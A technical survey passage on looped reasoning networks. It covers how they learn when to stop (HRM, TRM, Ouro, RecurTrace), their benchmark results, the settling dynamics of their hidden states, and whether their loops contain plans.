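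Training scores the answer after every segment and then continues from the same state, without passing the gradient back into earlier segments. A halting unit estimates two values, one for stopping and one for continuing. In the pseudocode of *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026), the target for stopping is 1 if the current answer is entirely correct and 0 otherwise. The target for continuing is the larger of the two values after the next segment. The unit therefore learns to estimate whether the puzzle is solved, and it isn't penalized for taking extra time.

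HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. It scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with only 1,000 training examples. Wang and colleagues report that a network that learned when to stop performed as well as one that ran for a fixed number of segments, while using far fewer segments on average. They also report that a network trained with at most eight segments improved when it ran for 16.

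An independent analysis, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models: Perspectives and Misconceptions* (2025), found that HRM's original evaluation code does not use the halting unit and runs every puzzle for the maximum number of segments. *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) describes the same procedure. Learned stopping reduced the computation needed to train HRM, but its test scores come from runs with fixed output timing.

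Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It keeps a current answer and a separate working state. In each round it updates the working state six times and then the answer once. Three rounds make one improvement step, which is 42 layers deep, and the network takes up to 16 steps. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists TRM's scores as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

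Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of the design at a time and measured accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Network | Accuracy | Layers per improvement step |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% | 24 |
| TRM | 87.4% | 42 |
| TRM with HRM's halting method | 86.1% | 42 |
| TRM with two separate modules | 82.4% | 42 |
| TRM with self-attention | 74.7% | 42 |
| TRM with fewer updates | 73.7% | 12 |
| TRM with the gradient limited to the last update | 56.5% | 42 |

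The halting method made almost no difference. Limiting how far back the gradient reached removed nearly all of the advantage over HRM, even though the network ran for just as long. The advantage therefore depended more on what training could adjust inside the loop than on how the network halted.

Park and Rusch (2026) retested the published networks in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. HRM scored 55.4%, close to its original figure, but TRM scored 75.7%, below its original figure. The difference probably comes from the choice of TRM version, since they used one with seven million parameters, the same size as the version with self-attention. However, *Speed is Confidence* (2026) reports about 86% for a TRM of that size, so this explanation is uncertain.

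### Learned gates against simpler signals

A gate trained together with the model determines both when the model stops looping and how much each loop counts in training. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* separates these two roles on a task in which a small network evaluates arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, using at most six loops. Some networks were trained with a gate. Others had no gate and were trained with a fixed weight for each loop (in one version, about 30%, 21%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 17%). After training, the researchers used the margin between the scores of the two most likely answers to decide when to stop the gateless networks.

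The gateless networks did better than the gated ones, reaching 99% accuracy with those weights in an average of 1.55 loops. When the training objective pulled the gates toward the same proportions, networks with the simplest gate needed 2.80 loops to reach 95%, and those with a larger gate needed 3.58. Neither kind reached 98%. When the objective favoured equal proportions instead, networks with the simplest gate did reach 98%, but needed 4.49 loops, compared with 2.66 for gateless networks with equal weights.

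To test whether the gates caused the problem, the researchers froze the trained networks and fitted new gates to them. A new gate stopped early and accurately on a network that had been trained with fixed weights, but on one that had been trained jointly with a gate, it did no better than the original gate. Joint training had weakened the network, so changing the stopping rule could not have fixed the problem. When one pair of networks ran all six loops, the one trained with fixed weights scored 100% and the one trained with a gate scored 76.1%.

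The results on Ouro are closer to even. The researchers compared its gate with the best simple signal, chosen on separate data, for two models on six tests. The simple signal was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. Most differences in accuracy were under one percentage point, and the results came from single runs. Both methods make the models answer faster. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the smaller model's gate cut the average from 4 loops to 2.80 and made answers 1.43 times as fast, while accuracy fell from 43.0% to 42.0%.

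These tests show that a looped model's own predictions contain most of the information needed to decide when to stop. They leave open whether Ouro's gate harmed training, as the gates in the arithmetic task did, because none of them involved retraining Ouro with fixed weights.

### Where extra loops change the answer

*RecurTrace* has the clearest case of a learned stopping rule that beats every fixed number of loops. Its researchers took Qwen3 models, froze their weights, and repeated three of the middle layers. The halting unit learns from a record of the errors at different depths. The target is to continue if any later loop would lower the error by more than a small margin:

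$$y_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \min_{t' > t} L_{t'} < L_t - \delta$$

Suppose the errors after four loops are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5. RecurTrace's target is to continue after each of the first three loops, because the error is much lower after the fourth. Ouro's rule would favour stopping after the second and third, since neither improved on the loop before it. RecurTrace's rule can therefore train a network to continue through loops that don't reduce the error, provided that training includes enough loops to reach the improvement.

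The researchers tested several rules on 2,400 mathematical word problems from MathQA, with a model of 1.7 billion parameters.

| Stopping rule | Correct answers | Average loops |
|---|---|---|
| Always one loop | 1,199 | 1.00 |
| Always two loops | 1,313 | 2.00 |
| Always eight loops | 1,287 | 8.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet | 1,199 | 1.00 |
| ACT or PonderNet, at least two loops | 1,313 | 2.00 |
| Stop when confident (margin) | 1,299 | 5.63 |
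| Learned confidence | 1,326 | 3.21 |
| Learned prediction that the current answer is wrong | 1,336 | 2.12 |
| RecurTrace, at least two loops | 1,366 | 2.04 |

The model answered 53 more questions correctly than with the best fixed number of loops, and the gain appeared in all three training runs. The model stopped at the two-loop minimum on 97.3% of the questions. On the other 65 or so, the extra loops corrected 56 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. The minimum, which the researchers set by hand, had already added 114 correct answers.

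Even ideal stopping, with the best depth chosen for each question in hindsight, would raise the model's score to only 61.0%, compared with 54.7% for two loops and 56.9% for RecurTrace. Luck must account for some of that improvement, because a model that answers a multiple-choice question at several depths has several chances to pick the right option.

ACT and PonderNet collapsed to one loop, although a PonderNet-style gate worked well on a frozen network in the arithmetic experiment. The results probably differ because longer arithmetic expressions need more loops, while few MathQA questions do, so a general preference for stopping early outweighs the rare benefit of continuing. RecurTrace doesn't treat the collapse as evidence against either method when the whole network is trained with it.

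### Answers that settle before the state does

A network may reach its final answer long before its hidden state stops changing. Knutson and colleagues had seen this in a maze network that alternated between two states with the same solution. Park and Rusch studied the cause in HRM and in the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a looped solver that stops when its state settles.

They found that part of the state keeps oscillating as it approaches its resting point, and that this part holds up the rest. If an oscillation shrinks by a factor $r$ at each step, the time it takes to fall to a fraction $\delta$ of its size is

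$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln r}$$

With $r = 0.9$, the oscillation shrinks to a thousandth of its initial size in 66 steps, and with $r = 0.99$ it takes 687. The other parts of the state might settle in 66 steps on their own, but if the slow oscillation keeps disturbing them, they settle only as fast as it does.

To test this, Park and Rusch let each network come close to its resting point, reduced or removed only the oscillating part, and then let the network run on unchanged. It settled sooner, by about as much as their formula predicted, and gave the same answer. But accuracy fell when they suppressed the oscillation in FPRM before the answer had stabilised.

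Their own network, QRR, has a state that can rotate without affecting the answer, and its stopping rule ignores that rotation. On Sudoku-Extreme, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. Its answer was wrong at 0.1% of stops, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. In mazes with a single solution, QRR took a median of 42 steps and FPRM took 36. These experiments cover only puzzle solvers. The evidence that language models finish early is less direct, and is mainly that Ouro and Geiping and colleagues' model lose little performance when stopped early.

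Running a loop longer adds no planning time if its useful computation has already finished. A high tick count or a state that is still changing is therefore weak evidence that a network is still working on the problem.

### Looking for plans in the loop

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, argue that a looped model can simulate reasoning in text inside its hidden state. They also trained language models that repeat four layers up to 12 times and found that accuracy roughly follows

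$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha \log D + \beta$$

where $D$ is the total number of layers applied. Each doubling of the depth adds about the same number of points. On simple reasoning tasks, accuracy rose 1.19 times as fast with added loops as with added separate layers. This shows that looping is an effective way to add depth, and that a loop could carry out a chain of reasoning. Whether trained models do so is a matter for studies of the hidden state.

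Geiping and colleagues plotted how their model's state changes from loop to loop. The state settled quickly for some tokens and slowly for others, such as the key words of a question. On prompts that need numerical reasoning, it sometimes moved in circles. They hope that looping lets a model explore several directions at once. The circular paths are consistent with this, but also with a calculation that explores only one direction.

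None of these results meets Taufeeque and colleagues' two conditions for a plan: predicting the network's behavior from its hidden state and controlling it by editing that state. Park and Rusch edited the state, but their edits changed how long the network took to settle and did not change its answer. Accuracy dropped when they suppressed the oscillation early, which shows that the oscillation helps produce the answer. The network could be using the oscillation to rule out digits one after another, much as the maze networks fill dead ends, or to compare alternatives.

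Sudoku would allow a sharper test. Wang and colleagues describe it as a problem that often requires long-term planning, though elimination alone can solve much of a puzzle. On the hardest puzzles, a solver may have to try a digit, follow its consequences and remove it if they conflict. A researcher could look in the network for representations of two candidate digits for one square, together with what each implies elsewhere, then strengthen one and check whether the network chooses it. Maze-Hard, another test that Park and Rusch used, would allow the same experiment with routes because one maze can have several equally short paths.

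Search also needs to store the results of options it has set aside, but an ordinary loop passes only its latest state to the next one. RecurTrace adds a memory that lets each repeated layer read its own values from up to three earlier loops. In tests beyond the model's training limit of eight loops, the memory raised accuracy from 33.1% to 49.8% on arithmetic and from 38.5% to 56.2% on tracking a changing state, both of which require keeping intermediate results. It lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 84.6% on following a chain of pointers, where only the current position matters. The memory makes search more feasible, but these tasks don't test search because they don't involve comparing alternatives.

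### Which developers use loops

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the most prominent developer connected with a looped language model. Its Seed research group built Ouro, a set of small looped models, with several universities and released the weights. This research project isn't evidence that ByteDance's commercial products use loops.

Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind call repeated layers a popular and successful approach. They describe written reasoning as a "cop out" when it is used for inferences that people make automatically. For tracking a changing situation, they favour recurrence from one token to the next. They are recommending a direction for research and don't say how Google builds Gemini.

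An outsider can't tell from a model's text whether the network looped internally, because the loop produces no words. Sheffield and colleagues propose that developers report the serial depth between readable points, which would reveal such a loop. For Geiping and colleagues' model, the number of layers between one written token and the next would rise from 8 to 132.
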